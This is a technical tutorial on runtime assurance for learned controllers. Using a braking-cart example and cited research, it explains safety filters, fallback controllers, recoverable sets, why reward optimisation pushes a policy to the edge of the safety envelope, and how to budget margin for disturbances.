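# Learned controllers that run at the edge of a runtime-assurance safety envelope

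## How a safety filter and a fallback controller contain a learned controller

Runtime assurance means monitoring a controller while it runs and overriding it when its next action would be unsafe. Engineers use it for controllers that perform well but that they cannot verify in advance, such as a neural network, a planner that searches for the best trajectory at every step, or a human pilot. They leave that controller in charge most of the time and add a simpler one whose behaviour they have analysed. Safety then depends on the simpler controller and on the mechanism that hands control to it.

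One such system is already in service on fighter aircraft. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller in that case was the pilot, but the arrangement is the same for a neural network.

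### The parts and the loop

The learned controller, a policy or planner built to maximise some measure of performance, is untrusted, while the fallback controller is trusted. The safety filter sits between them and the physical system. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter as a combination of the fallback controller, a monitor that measures how safe a proposed action is, and a rule for when and how to step in.

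The control loop runs many times a second. Sensors measure the system's state, such as its position and speed. The learned controller proposes an action, and the monitor predicts where that action would lead. If the result is acceptable, the action goes to the motors or brakes unchanged. If it isn't, the filter substitutes either the fallback controller's action or a safe action close to the proposed one. Each substitution is called an intervention.

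Nothing in this loop depends on how the learned controller works inside, which is much of its appeal. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the filter gets no harder to verify as the learned controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again each time they retrain the controller. Approvers should also keep in mind their caution that runtime assurance is meant to raise confidence in a system, not to replace the need for some initial confidence in the main controller.

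The Simplex architecture, the best-known design of this kind, was first developed to address a problem with software upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes plants that kept outdated control software because a faulty replacement could halt production. The standard protection was to run the same program on several computers and take the majority output. This doesn't work for upgrades, because a new version has no effect if only a minority of the computers run it, and a bug in it brings the system down if the majority do. Simplex let the new software control the plant while a trusted "safety unit" supervised it. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, demonstrated it on a computer balancing an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to insert any bugs they liked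 into the running control program. They reported that these changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

Lui Sha later summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha (2008) argued in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that a complex controller's command is safe to execute if the resulting state stays within the stability margin, even if nobody can tell whether the command is correct. His example was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay inside the envelope that the secondary controller can handle.

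### Where the learned controller comes from

Much of the recent work on safety filters concerns controllers that come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Hamilton (2022), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, sets out the usual terms. A policy is a function from what the controller observes to the action it takes (control engineers would call it a feedback controller). After each step the environment supplies a reward, which is a single number. The return is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less:

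J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of J, so a safety requirement influences the policy only if it changes the reward, the course of the episode, or the training procedure. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees that each family of methods gives once the controller is running. It lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the system's dynamics.

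Algorithms also differ in whose actions they learn from. An on-policy algorithm, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learns from actions that the current policy selected, while an off-policy algorithm, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can also learn from actions that another policy selected. This difference matters when a safety filter is in the loop, because the action that reaches the system may not be the one the policy chose.

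### Admissible states and recoverable states

A safety requirement usually starts as a constraint on the state at one moment. For example, two aircraft must be at least 30 metres apart, or a vehicle must not be touching a wall. The states that satisfy every such constraint form the admissible set.

Having the filter enforce exactly that set would not work, because the set includes states from which a violation is unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car is admissible because it has hit nothing, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash. Looking one step ahead doesn't help much either. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that physical systems have inertia, so by the time the next state breaks a constraint it may be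 too late to correct.

A small example makes the quantities concrete. A cart rolls towards a wall at speed v, at distance d. Its brakes can slow it by at most a = 5 m/s², and the fallback controller simply applies them in full. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the cart covers v²/(2a) before it comes to rest. It is admissible as long as d ≥ 0. It is recoverable only as long as

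d ≥ v²/(2a).

The cart needs 2.5 metres to stop from 5 m/s, 10 metres from 10 m/s, and 40 metres from 20 m/s. If the filter runs ten times a second, a cart moving at 10 m/s covers a metre between checks. A filter that tested only whether the next position was admissible would not reject a proposal until the cart was about a metre from the wall, some nine metres too late.

The recoverable set, called the "safety envelope" in runtime assurance, contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system admissible from then on. The margin is the distance from the current state to the edge of that set, in the units of the constraint. A cart at 12 metres and 10 m/s has a margin of 2 metres. Older texts can use the term differently. Sha and colleagues defined a safety margin relative to the accident itself, and illustrated it as the shortest distance to the edge of a cliff. By that definition,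 the same cart has a margin of 12 metres.

The recoverable set also depends on the fallback. If the cart's fallback brakes at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s, even though the brakes could stop the cart in less. The viability kernel is the set of all states from which some permitted controller could keep the system safe, and each fallback's recoverable set is a subset of it.

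### Checking by formula and checking by simulation

A filter can use two methods to test whether a state is recoverable. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) call them explicit and implicit in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*.

An explicit check uses a function h, worked out beforehand, that is zero or positive exactly on the set the filter enforces. A state s passes if h(s) ≥ 0. For the cart,

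h(d, v) = d − v²/(2a),

which is also its margin. More complicated systems may need several such functions, and all of them must be non-negative. For h to be any use, the set it describes must be control invariant, meaning that from every state in the set some available action leads to a state in the same set. The word "same" carries the weight. The definition that Hamilton and colleagues print asks only for an admissible next state, and a cart 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s would satisfy that for a while and then crash.

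An implicit check uses a simulation instead of a formula. The monitor simulates the fallback from the state in question, using a model of the system, and accepts the state if the simulated run stays admissible throughout. The difficulty is deciding how long to simulate. If the cart again starts 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, one second of full braking takes it 7.5 metres. It is still admissible, half a metre short of the wall, but it is moving at 5 m/s and needs another 2.5 metres to stop. A one-second simulation would therefore accept a state from which the fallback can't prevent a collision. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, also require the simulated run to reach, within a fixed number of steps, a set in which the fallback is known to keep the system indefinitely. For the cart, that set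 could be the states in which it is standing still short of the wall.

The explicit check is fast at run time, but finding h is hard. If the dynamics and constraints are linear, standard methods produce a suitable fallback and switching test together, but Mehmood and colleagues say that there is no direct approach for nonlinear systems. Goodall and Belardinelli observe that the computation needed for exact reachability grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The implicit check is easier to build but has to run a simulation at every step.

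In practice a filter often enforces a set smaller than the true recoverable set, because verification tools use conservative approximations. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, report that the accumulated error typically leaves the verified region too small, so that control passes to the fallback more often than necessary. They extend the region while the system runs, proving further states safe as the learned controller tries to reach them. Overestimating the recoverable set is more serious. Both kinds of check depend on a model, and when the real system departs from it, for instance through disturbance or delay, a state that passes may not be recoverable.

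### What the filter executes

Write s for the current state, p for the action the learned controller proposes, and b(s) for the fallback's action. Let f(s, u) be the state that the model predicts one step after action u, and let R be the recoverable set. A switching filter, the kind used in Simplex, executes

u = p if f(s, p) is in R, and u = b(s) otherwise.

The safety proof is by induction. The system starts in R. If the filter accepts a proposal, the next state is in R because the monitor has checked it. If the filter rejects the proposal, the fallback acts, and by the definition of R it keeps the system recoverable. So the system never leaves R, whatever the learned controller proposes. The proof's strength is that it doesn't depend on the learned controller's quality, but this also makes safety alone a low bar. Mehmood and colleagues remark that a filter could achieve it by rejecting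 everything. They therefore prove a second property, transparency, which means that under suitable conditions a controller that proposes only recoverable actions keeps full control.

A projection filter makes the smallest change that will do. It executes

u = the action closest to p among those for which f(s, u) is in R.

Filters based on control barrier functions, which Hamilton and colleagues call "active set-invariance filters", work this way. They usually replace the test on the next state with a condition on how fast h is changing. At the edge of the set, where h = 0, the action must not make h fall. An optimiser finds the nearest action that meets the condition.

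The cart example shows how the two filters differ. Suppose the cart is 10.5 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s, with a margin of half a metre, and the learned controller proposes to coast for the next tenth of a second. Coasting would leave the cart 9.5 metres from the wall, still moving at 10 m/s, which is outside R, so either filter would intervene. The switching filter brakes at the full 5 m/s², which keeps the margin at half a metre. The projection filter brakes at about 2.5 m/s², just enough to bring the cart to the edge of R with no margin left.

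Shields and predictive filters also belong to this family. A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions, and some shields remove them before the learned controller chooses. It is usually computed on a finite model of the system, with methods from model checking and game theory. The term is used loosely, though, and Goodall and Belardinelli call their switching filter a shield. A predictive filter checks a whole plan, which begins with the proposed action and continues with a way back to safety. In the version by Mehmood and colleagues, the filter always stores the last plan that passed, and if a new plan fails or the check runs out of time, it keeps following the stored plan. Even the fallback can be unverified, because the system only follows plans that have passed the check.

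### How near the edge, and whose safety

Boundary-riding and filter reliance are distinct but easily confused. A filtered system is boundary-riding if it spends much of its time at or near the edge of the recoverable set because reward is higher there. A learned controller shows filter reliance if it proposes unsafe actions that the filter has to correct.

A system can run at the edge of the envelope without relying on its filter, or rely on the filter without coming near the edge. Suppose one learned controller approaches the wall at 10 m/s and proposes full braking at exactly 10 metres. The cart stays on the boundary all the way to the wall, but the filter never intervenes, and switching it off would change nothing in the nominal run. Suppose a second controller never proposes braking, and its engineers have set the filter to intervene whenever the margin would drop below 5 metres. The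 fallback starts braking at about 15 metres, and the cart stops about 5 metres short of the wall. This system never comes near the edge, but with the filter off the cart would hit the wall at full speed.

An engineer can read margin from the states the system passes through, but not filter reliance, because a cart that begins full braking at 10 metres traces the same path whether the command came from the policy or from the fallback. As Cao and colleagues explain, many different unsafe proposals can map to the same executed action. To find reliance, an engineer has to log the proposals themselves or evaluate every trained policy both with and without the filter, as Hamilton and colleagues did.

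## Judging whether the reward will push the controller to the edge

A filtered system ends up at the edge of its recoverable set when the reward is higher there. A designer can often check for this before training, sometimes with a page of algebra.

### The cart under two rewards

Put the cart from the previous section 40 metres from the wall, at rest, and ask it to reach the wall and stop there in the least time. It can speed up and brake at 5 m/s². Each metre takes 1/v seconds, so at every distance the cart should go as fast as it safely can. The highest speed that the recoverable set allows at distance d is

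v = √(2ad),

and this curve is the edge of the set. The quickest run accelerates for 20 metres, meets the curve at 14.1 m/s, and then follows it down to the wall under full braking. For the whole second half of the distance the cart has no margin.

The cart could brake more gently, at a constant rate b below 5 m/s², and still stop at the wall. The trip would then take T(b) = 4√(1 + 5/b) seconds.

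| Braking rate (m/s²) | Trip time (s) | Margin when braking starts (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 5.66 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 5.81 | 2.1 |
| 4.0 | 6.00 | 4.4 |
| 3.0 | 6.53 | 10.0 |

In this task, adding about a third of a second to the trip adds 4.4 metres of margin at the moment when the cart is moving fastest. But a controller that maximises a reward of minus the trip time will still choose the first row, because nothing in the reward offsets the extra time.

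Suppose the cart's job is instead to inspect the track. Its reward per second peaks at 2 m/s, and its station is 5 metres short of the wall. Stopping from 2 m/s takes 0.4 metres, so the margin never falls below 5 metres. The filter never has to intervene, and enlarging the recoverable set would not change the best policy. The low speed alone does not ensure this. If the trip and the episode ended at the wall, every moment spent below 2 m/s would lose reward, so the cart would again brake as late and as hard as it could, staying at the edge of the recoverable set for the last 0.4 metres.

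### The multiplier as a price

The general version comes from constrained optimisation. Suppose a designer maximises a return J(x) subject to g(x) ≤ c. At a well-behaved optimum the gradients satisfy ∇J = λ∇g for some multiplier λ ≥ 0. If the optimum lies strictly inside the limit, λ is zero. If it lies on the limit, λ is normally positive, and it gives the rate at which the best return would rise if the designer relaxed c. (It can be zero there as well, when the unconstrained optimum happens to fall exactly on the limit.)

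The cart in a hurry must keep b ≤ 5 m/s² to stay recoverable. Differentiating T gives a multiplier of 0.28 seconds per m/s², so a cart that could brake at 5.1 m/s² would save about 0.03 seconds.

The multiplier also shows how large a penalty must be to move the optimum away from the edge. A smaller penalty can look like a safeguard in the reward function but has no effect on the optimum. Suppose the designer adds a comfort penalty of w seconds for each m/s² of braking. With w = 0.2, the penalty is smaller than the multiplier, so the best braking rate is still 5 m/s² and the cart still runs at the edge. With w = 0.5, the best rate drops to about 3.6 m/s² and the cart starts braking with 6.5 metres of margin.

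The argument does not always hold in reverse, because the unconstrained optimum can break the limit while the constrained optimum stays well inside it. Suppose a delivery robot's shortest route goes through a gap that is too narrow for it, and the only other route crosses an open hall. The best policy without the constraint takes the gap, but adding the constraint makes the best policy cross the hall with metres to spare.

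### Safety as a budget

Much of the reinforcement learning literature treats safety as a budget on expected cost, and in that setting the backwards argument does hold. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step carries a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must maximise its expected return J_r while keeping its expected discounted cost J_c at or below a budget B. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves, for finite sets of states and actions, that if some policy stays within the budget and every unconstrained optimum exceeds it, then every constrained optimum has J_c = B.

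The proof uses each policy's occupancy measure ρ(s, a), which is the share of discounted time the policy spends taking action a in state s. Return and cost are both weighted sums over ρ, and any blend of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, so the problem becomes a linear programme. Suppose the cost budget is 25, a cautious policy has a return of 100 and a cost of 15, and the best unconstrained policy has a return of 160 and a cost of 65. Blending their occupancy measures, with 20% of the weight on the second, gives a policy with a return of 112 and a cost of exactly 25, so the cautious policy wasn't optimal. The same construction improves on any policy with budget left over.

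The result carries over to neural networks only if the network can represent the constrained optimum. Fan and colleagues add a local version. A policy under budget can increase its return by using some of the remaining cost budget if the gradients of return and cost have a positive inner product, so a step that raises one tends to raise the other.

They then build an algorithm that seeks the limit on purpose. Write g_r and g_c for the two gradients and δ = J_c − B for the distance from the budget, negative when there is some left. Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, each update moves the policy along

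g_r − (g_r·g_c / |g_c|²) g_c − ηδ g_c / |g_c|.

The first two terms raise the return while leaving the cost unchanged to first order. The last term, with strength η, moves the cost towards the budget from either side. δ converges to zero given exact gradients and some regularity conditions. Fan and colleagues tested a practical version, built on PPO, on one Safety-Gymnasium navigation task. It earned more reward than two existing methods, CRPO and ESPO, and kept its cost near the limit, while theirs settled well below it. They caution that one task does not establish a general ranking.

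The two methods that stopped short of the limit are at least as interesting to someone approving a controller. Even when the optimum is on the limit, a particular training run may not reach it. A controller's comfortable margin may be the result of weak optimisation, and a better algorithm or a longer run could remove it without any change to the reward.

The method's last term also raises cost whenever there is budget left, even if the extra cost brings no reward. In a task like track inspection, where the best policy sits well inside the limit, this would push the controller outwards for no benefit. The method is proven to converge to a stationary point on the limit, which need not be the best permitted policy. A designer should therefore establish that the limit binds before using the method.

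Only part of this transfers to a recoverable set. Using up a cost budget doesn't determine where the system is, since a policy can cross a hazard in one episode and keep well clear of it in the next. A hard safety requirement corresponds to a budget of zero. Every safe policy then uses its budget exactly, whether its margin is one centimetre or ten metres, so the theorem is still true but gives no information about margin. The blending step also fails, because even a 1% share of an unsafe policy exceeds a budget of zero.

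The multiplier carries over, and so does the theorem when the cost measures closeness to the edge. Suppose a designer allows the margin to be below 2 metres for 5% of discounted time on average. If the best policy without that limit would exceed 5%, the best policy with it will spend the full 5% below 2 metres.

### The optimality theorem for filtered learning

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under hard limits, a learner can train behind a filter and still find the best safe policy. An action is safe in state s if every next state possible under the model lies in the viability kernel Ω. A perfect filter φ leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces each unsafe action with a safe one.

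The filtered environment is the original environment with φ built in. When the learner proposes action a in state s, the environment executes φ(s, a), and the next state and reward follow from the executed action. The learner therefore cannot distinguish the filter from the physics.

The theorem has three parts. First, the system stays in Ω throughout training, whatever the learner proposes. Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted problems with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment. Third, a trained policy whose return is within ε of the best in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy's return, provided it runs through the same filter.

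The proof of the third part compares two equations for the best achievable value V. In the filtered environment,

V(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ],

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). For the best safe policy,

V(s) = max over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ].

Over all actions a, the values of φ(s, a) are exactly the safe actions. The two equations are therefore the same, and they have a single solution because γ is below 1. The learned policy's return in the filtered environment also equals the return of its executed actions in the original one, which completes the argument.

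The cart example shows that a learner can do this with a very simple policy. If the policy proposes full throttle at every step, a switching filter starts braking at the last possible moment, so the cart makes the quickest possible run to the wall, or as close to the quickest as the filter's checking rate allows. This policy runs at the boundary and relies completely on the filter, and it is close to perfect by the theorem's standard.

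Each assumption needs checking. Every training episode must start in Ω. The dynamics, the reward and the filter must not change over time, and rewards must be bounded. Convergence also depends on the algorithm's usual conditions, such as enough exploration. The hardest assumption to meet is that a perfect filter exists. If the model includes Gaussian disturbances, gusts of any size are possible, so no action is safe in the required sense and Ω is empty. The designer therefore has to bound the disturbances, and the guarantee covers only those within the bound.

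Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed point inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, it follows a circle as fast as possible inside the wall. The tasks have 72 and 40 observation dimensions, respectively, too many for exact reachability analysis, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a fallback and a safety value function, from which they built two filters. The value-based filter checks safety explicitly with the learned function, while the rollout-based filter checks it implicitly by simulating runs of up to 100 steps that must reach a standstill or another state known to be safe.

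They trained SAC behind each filter with five random seeds. For comparison, they trained SAC without a filter, ending the episode at any violation, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard method for keeping expected cost within a budget. The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. Even after they tuned its safety threshold for the best combination of return and violations, the value-based filter allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered method.

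Final returns with the filters matched or exceeded those of the other methods. On Circle, training with the rollout-based filter converged faster and reached a clearly higher return than unfiltered SAC. The theorem doesn't predict that gain. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter removed unproductive exploration near the wall, in which case the gain would come from the learning process rather than the location of the optimum.

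### The most permissive filter

Based on their theorem, Oh and colleagues recommend training and deploying with the most permissive safety filter available. This is sound advice about return, because a filter that enforces a larger set permits every policy that a stricter one permits, so the best achievable return is at least as high.

As safety advice, it depends heavily on the model. The filtered objective counts only reward, so between two policies that are both safe in the model, one with a centimetre of margin beats one with four metres if it earns slightly more. Suppose the cart is at the edge of the envelope, moving at 10 m/s and 10 metres from the wall, and the brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² instead of 5. It hits the wall at 3.2 m/s. A cart that had planned to brake at 4 m/s² would have been 12.5 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, and the fallback could still have stopped it in 11.1 metres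 with the weakened brakes.

A perfect filter also removes an indirect reason for the controller to stay away from the wall. When SAC trains without a filter in a noisy simulator, a crash ends the episode and the learner loses any reward it would have earned afterward, so it benefits from keeping some distance. With the filter, no crash ever happens in the model, so driving close to the wall no longer risks losing reward this way. The reported experiments do not test how this affects the car when its dynamics differ from those the filter simulated.

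The recipe is reasonable if "available" assumes a filter that already allows for the disturbances, delays and model errors that the system has to survive. The margin needed for those has to be calculated separately. If the filter is built on the nominal model, the recipe makes the optimiser operate where safety depends on that model being accurate.

### When safe policies come close to the edge

One alternative is to put clearance into the value function. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's safety value as roughly the smallest clearance from failure that it will have from now on under the worst disturbance. The method caps the task return at clearance multiplied by a scale K, so the learner benefits from more reward only while the return is below that cap.

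To recover the best safe policy, the cap must never bind on any policy that is safe. Rao and colleagues show that it is enough to take K at least

K* = (2 − γ)R / ((1 − γ)δ),

where R is the largest possible reward per step and δ is the clearance of whichever safe policy comes closest to the edge. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, K* is 101 for a clearance of one metre and 10,100 for a clearance of one centimetre. As δ goes to zero, K* goes to infinity. The best policy may well keep further away than δ, so the condition is a cautious one. The theory covers finite sets of states. In a continuous system, safe policies can usually start arbitrarily close to the edge, so a designer should expect δ to be zero.

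A second theorem covers that case. For a finite K, the loss of return is at most the price of keeping a clearance of

ζ = (2 − γ)R / ((1 − γ)K),

provided that some safe policy does keep it. The price is the difference between the best safe return and the best return among policies whose clearance never falls below ζ. If reward near the edge is only slightly higher, as it is for the cart, a moderate K loses little. If the reward is concentrated at the edge, the designer has to accept a lower return or raise K. Rao and colleagues warn that a very large K can make training numerically unstable, and in practice they tune it by hand, as high as they can.

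They tested a neural-network version on 11 simulated control tasks with an adversary supplying the disturbances. Its mean cost was at most 0.03 on every task. Its return was higher than that of a learned least-restrictive filter on ten of the 11, for example 3,267 against 1,170 on the Hopper task, where a one-legged robot hops forward. This suggests that approximate filters can substantially reduce return. It doesn't contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which assumes a perfect filter and a learner that has converged.

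### Resting points that the filter creates

Projection filters can also make a system stop at the edge for a reason unrelated to reward. They can create equilibria on the boundary, which are points where the filtered command is zero. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) study how to remove them in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*.

For example, a robot moves in a plane, and its command sets its velocity. Its goal is the origin, and a round obstacle of radius 1 metre is centred at (3, 0), with coordinates in metres. The robot approaches from the far side of the obstacle with the command (−k₁x, −k₂y). At (4, 0), on the obstacle's edge, the command points straight into the obstacle. The projection filter removes the part of the command that would carry the robot inside. Here that is the whole command, so the robot stops.

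The gains determine whether the robot stays there. If something nudges it round the obstacle by a small angle θ, the filtered command changes that angle at the rate (4k₁ − k₂)θ. The angle grows and the robot slides round to the goal when k₂ is less than 4k₁, but if k₂ is greater, the robot returns to the same spot after every such nudge. A controller that corrects sideways error this strongly gets stuck for good, although it would reach the goal from anywhere without the obstacle and the filter.

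Chen and colleagues found both kinds of equilibrium in simulations of this type of robot. In a disc-shaped safe region, their initial controller had two unwanted equilibria on the boundary, one of them stable. In a box with five elliptical obstacles, it had three stable equilibria and one unstable one. They then used simulated runs from many starting points to tune the controller's gains and two filter settings together. Afterwards, they observed no unwanted equilibria in the disc and only unstable ones among the ellipses. Around a single round obstacle, one unstable equilibrium is the best a linear controller can achieve, for topological reasons.

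Getting stuck needs a different remedy from boundary-riding. A stuck system stands still while the filter intervenes at every step, unlike a boundary-riding one, which keeps moving and earns a high return. Adding a reward for margin won't free a linear controller with fixed gains. A learner that trains behind the filter at least has an incentive to find a way around, because standing still brings little reward in most tasks.

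### Questions to ask before training

1. What would the best policy do if there were no safety limit? The designer can solve a simplified version of the task, or train without a filter in simulation. If the result keeps well inside the recoverable set, as the inspection cart does, the reward gives no reason to go near the edge. If it breaks the limit, the best safe policy may be at the edge or may take another route altogether, so the next question matters more.

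2. How much return does a metre of margin cost? Shrinking the set that the filter enforces by one metre, then by two, and solving the simplified task each time gives an estimate of the multiplier. A low price means that the designer can demand margin and lose almost nothing. It does not mean that the controller will keep any unprompted.

3. Does any term in the reward pull the other way, and is it strong enough? Penalties for wear, energy or discomfort move the optimum off the edge only if they exceed the multiplier there. A penalty for violations applies to crossing the edge and may leave closeness free, especially in a simulator without noise or behind a filter that prevents every violation.

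4. Is the safety requirement a budget? If the limit binds, the designer should set the budget at a level that would be acceptable if the controller used all of it, in every month of operation.

5. What does the model leave out? A policy at the edge is safe only for the disturbances, delays and braking performance that the filter's model includes. If nobody can state those bounds, the margin has to come from somewhere other than the optimiser.

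6. Does the controller's command ever point straight into a constraint, with the goal on the other side? With a projection filter, the designer can simulate the filtered system from a grid of starting points and look for runs that stop short of the goal. Any cluster of such runs marks a stable resting point, and the gains or the filter's settings need to change.

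## Working out how much margin the fallback needs

A filter built on the nominal model leaves the fallback no margin for a worn brake or a late command. The designer therefore calculates how much extra distance the fallback would need with such faults, and keeps the system at least that far inside the edge of the safety envelope.

### A margin budget for the cart

The cart is approaching the wall at 10 m/s with brakes that should deliver 5 m/s², so on the nominal model it needs 10 metres to stop. Suppose that the brakes may deliver only 4.5 m/s², that 0.1 seconds may pass before the fallback's command takes effect, and that the range sensor may overstate the distance by 0.2 metres. The cart then needs

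v²/(2 × 4.5) + 0.1v + 0.2 = 12.31 metres.

| Item | At 10 m/s (m) | At 6 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at 5 m/s² | 10.00 | 3.60 |
| Braking of 4.5 instead of 5 m/s² | 1.11 | 0.40 |
| Delay of 0.1 s | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Range error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total needed | 12.31 | 4.80 |

Suppose two learned controllers share this fallback, and each hands over when the sensor reads 10 metres. The cautious one is moving at 6 m/s and, even with all three faults, stops with 5.2 metres to spare. The fast one is moving at 10 m/s, exactly on the nominal edge. With the same faults, its stopping distance is 2.31 metres too long, and it hits the wall at about 4.6 m/s.

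A disturbance that pushes the cart towards the wall has the same effect as weaker brakes. A downhill slope of about three degrees reduces braking by 0.5 m/s², so the figure of 4.5 m/s² could describe sound brakes on that slope or worn brakes on level track. Worn brakes on the slope leave only 4 m/s², and the braking distance rises to 12.5 metres. Either one alone adds 1.11 metres, but together they add 2.5 metres, so the designer should add up the losses of braking before converting them into distance.

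The delay adds one metre to the stopping distance only if the cart's speed stays constant. If the learned controller's last command was full throttle, the cart gains 0.5 m/s in that tenth of a second and the delay adds 2.16 metres. A controller that maximises speed may well be at full throttle when the filter intervenes, so the budget should use the worst command that could still be in force.

The time between checks matters most in a filter that tests only the current state. Such a filter can detect a problem a full period late, which adds another metre to the margin at 10 m/s and ten checks a second. A filter that predicts the state at the next check, like those in the first section, already accounts for this delay if its prediction is accurate.

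A range error adds an equal distance to the margin the fallback needs, but a speed error can add more. If the speedometer reads 0.2 m/s too low, the cart needs about 0.45 metres of extra braking distance.

Adding the worst case of every item gives a cautious total, because the faults may seldom coincide. To claim a smaller total, the designer needs evidence that the faults are independent, because rain, for instance, can lengthen braking and disrupt a range sensor at the same time.

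### Enforced margin and accidental margin

The designer can put this budget into the filter by enforcing

d ≥ v²/9 + 0.1v + 0.2.

At 10 metres from the wall, the permitted speed falls from 10 m/s to about 8.95 m/s, but a cart that reaches the new edge without accelerating can still stop with all three faults present. If no fault occurs, it stops in 8 metres, 2 metres short of the wall.

A learner that trains behind the tightened filter will still go to the edge if reward is higher there, but the fallback can handle states at the new edge. Optimisation therefore does not remove margin that the filter enforces.

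The cautious controller's 5.2 metres of margin, by contrast, came from driving slowly, and nothing in the system required it. Suppose engineers run that controller for a year behind the nominal filter, record no collisions, and then install the fast controller. The year's record contains no evidence about a handover at 10 m/s and 10 metres. The margin disappears even though the fallback, the filter and the safety limit are unchanged.

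Enforcing the margin also makes errors in the budget more serious. If the budget underestimates brake wear, it allows the controller to go closer to the limit than is safe. An optimiser will use that extra distance, while a cautious controller can stay far enough back that the error goes unnoticed.

Process engineers face the same trade-off and call the margin "back-off". A chemical plant's most profitable operating point often lies on a limit, such as a maximum temperature, so operators run the plant just far enough inside the limit that ordinary fluctuations do not cross it. With steadier control, the plant needs less back-off and can make more profit.

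The multiplier from the previous section can be used to bound the return lost to this gap. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) proves a bound of this kind for a policy that must stay in a safe set from step 0 to step T with probability at least 1 − δ. Requiring the expected share of steps spent inside the set to be at least 1 − δ/(T + 1) is stricter but easier to train on. It guarantees the original requirement because any run that leaves the set spends at least one of its T + 1 steps outside. Training on the stricter requirement lowers the return by at most λδT/(T + 1), where λ is the multiplier of the stricter problem. The proof assumes that the learner can represent any policy.

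The same reasoning applies to the cart's 40-metre trip. Planning to brake at 4.5 m/s² instead of 5 lengthens the trip by 0.155 seconds. The multiplier at the new limit is 0.34 seconds per m/s², so the 0.5 m/s² change adds at most 0.17 seconds. The multiplier at the old limit, 0.28, gives 0.14 seconds, which is slightly too low. To avoid underestimating the added time, the designer should use the multiplier at the tightened limit.

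### The recoverable set as a game

A budget added up by hand works for a cart. For a system with many interacting states, the designer needs a definition that a computer can apply, and the usual one treats the disturbance as an opponent. Let w be the disturbance, which can take any value in a bounded set W, and let ℓ(s) be the clearance from the nearest constraint, positive when the state is admissible. Then define

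V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of [ min over w in W of V(f(s, a, w)) ] }.

The controller chooses its action a, and the opponent replies with the disturbance that does the most harm. V(s) is the largest clearance that the controller can guarantee to maintain from state s onward. The robust recoverable set contains the states where V is positive. The designer can find the set for a particular fallback by replacing the maximum over a with the fallback's action.

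If W contains pushes of up to 0.5 m/s², the cart's opponent pushes towards the wall at every step, and the cart is safe when d > v²/9. This matches the braking part of the budget. The game can include delay as an extra state variable that stores the command that has not yet reached the brakes.

The designer has to know W, but not how likely each disturbance is or in what order disturbances will arrive. The calculation gives no guarantee for disturbances outside W. Suppose the cart is at the robust edge, 11.11 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, and the push is 0.6 m/s² instead of 0.5. The cart then hits the wall at 1.5 m/s. The small excess causes only a low-speed impact, but V can't be used to predict that, because the game only includes pushes up to 0.5 m/s².

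### How far a disturbance can carry the system over the limit

Input-to-state safety describes what happens as the disturbance grows. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, define it for the set where a barrier function h is at least zero. The set is input-to-state safe if, under every disturbance no larger than some stated size, the system stays in the slightly larger set

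h(s) + γ(D) ≥ 0,

where D is the largest disturbance that occurs and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The state may cross the original limit, but only by an amount that depends on D.

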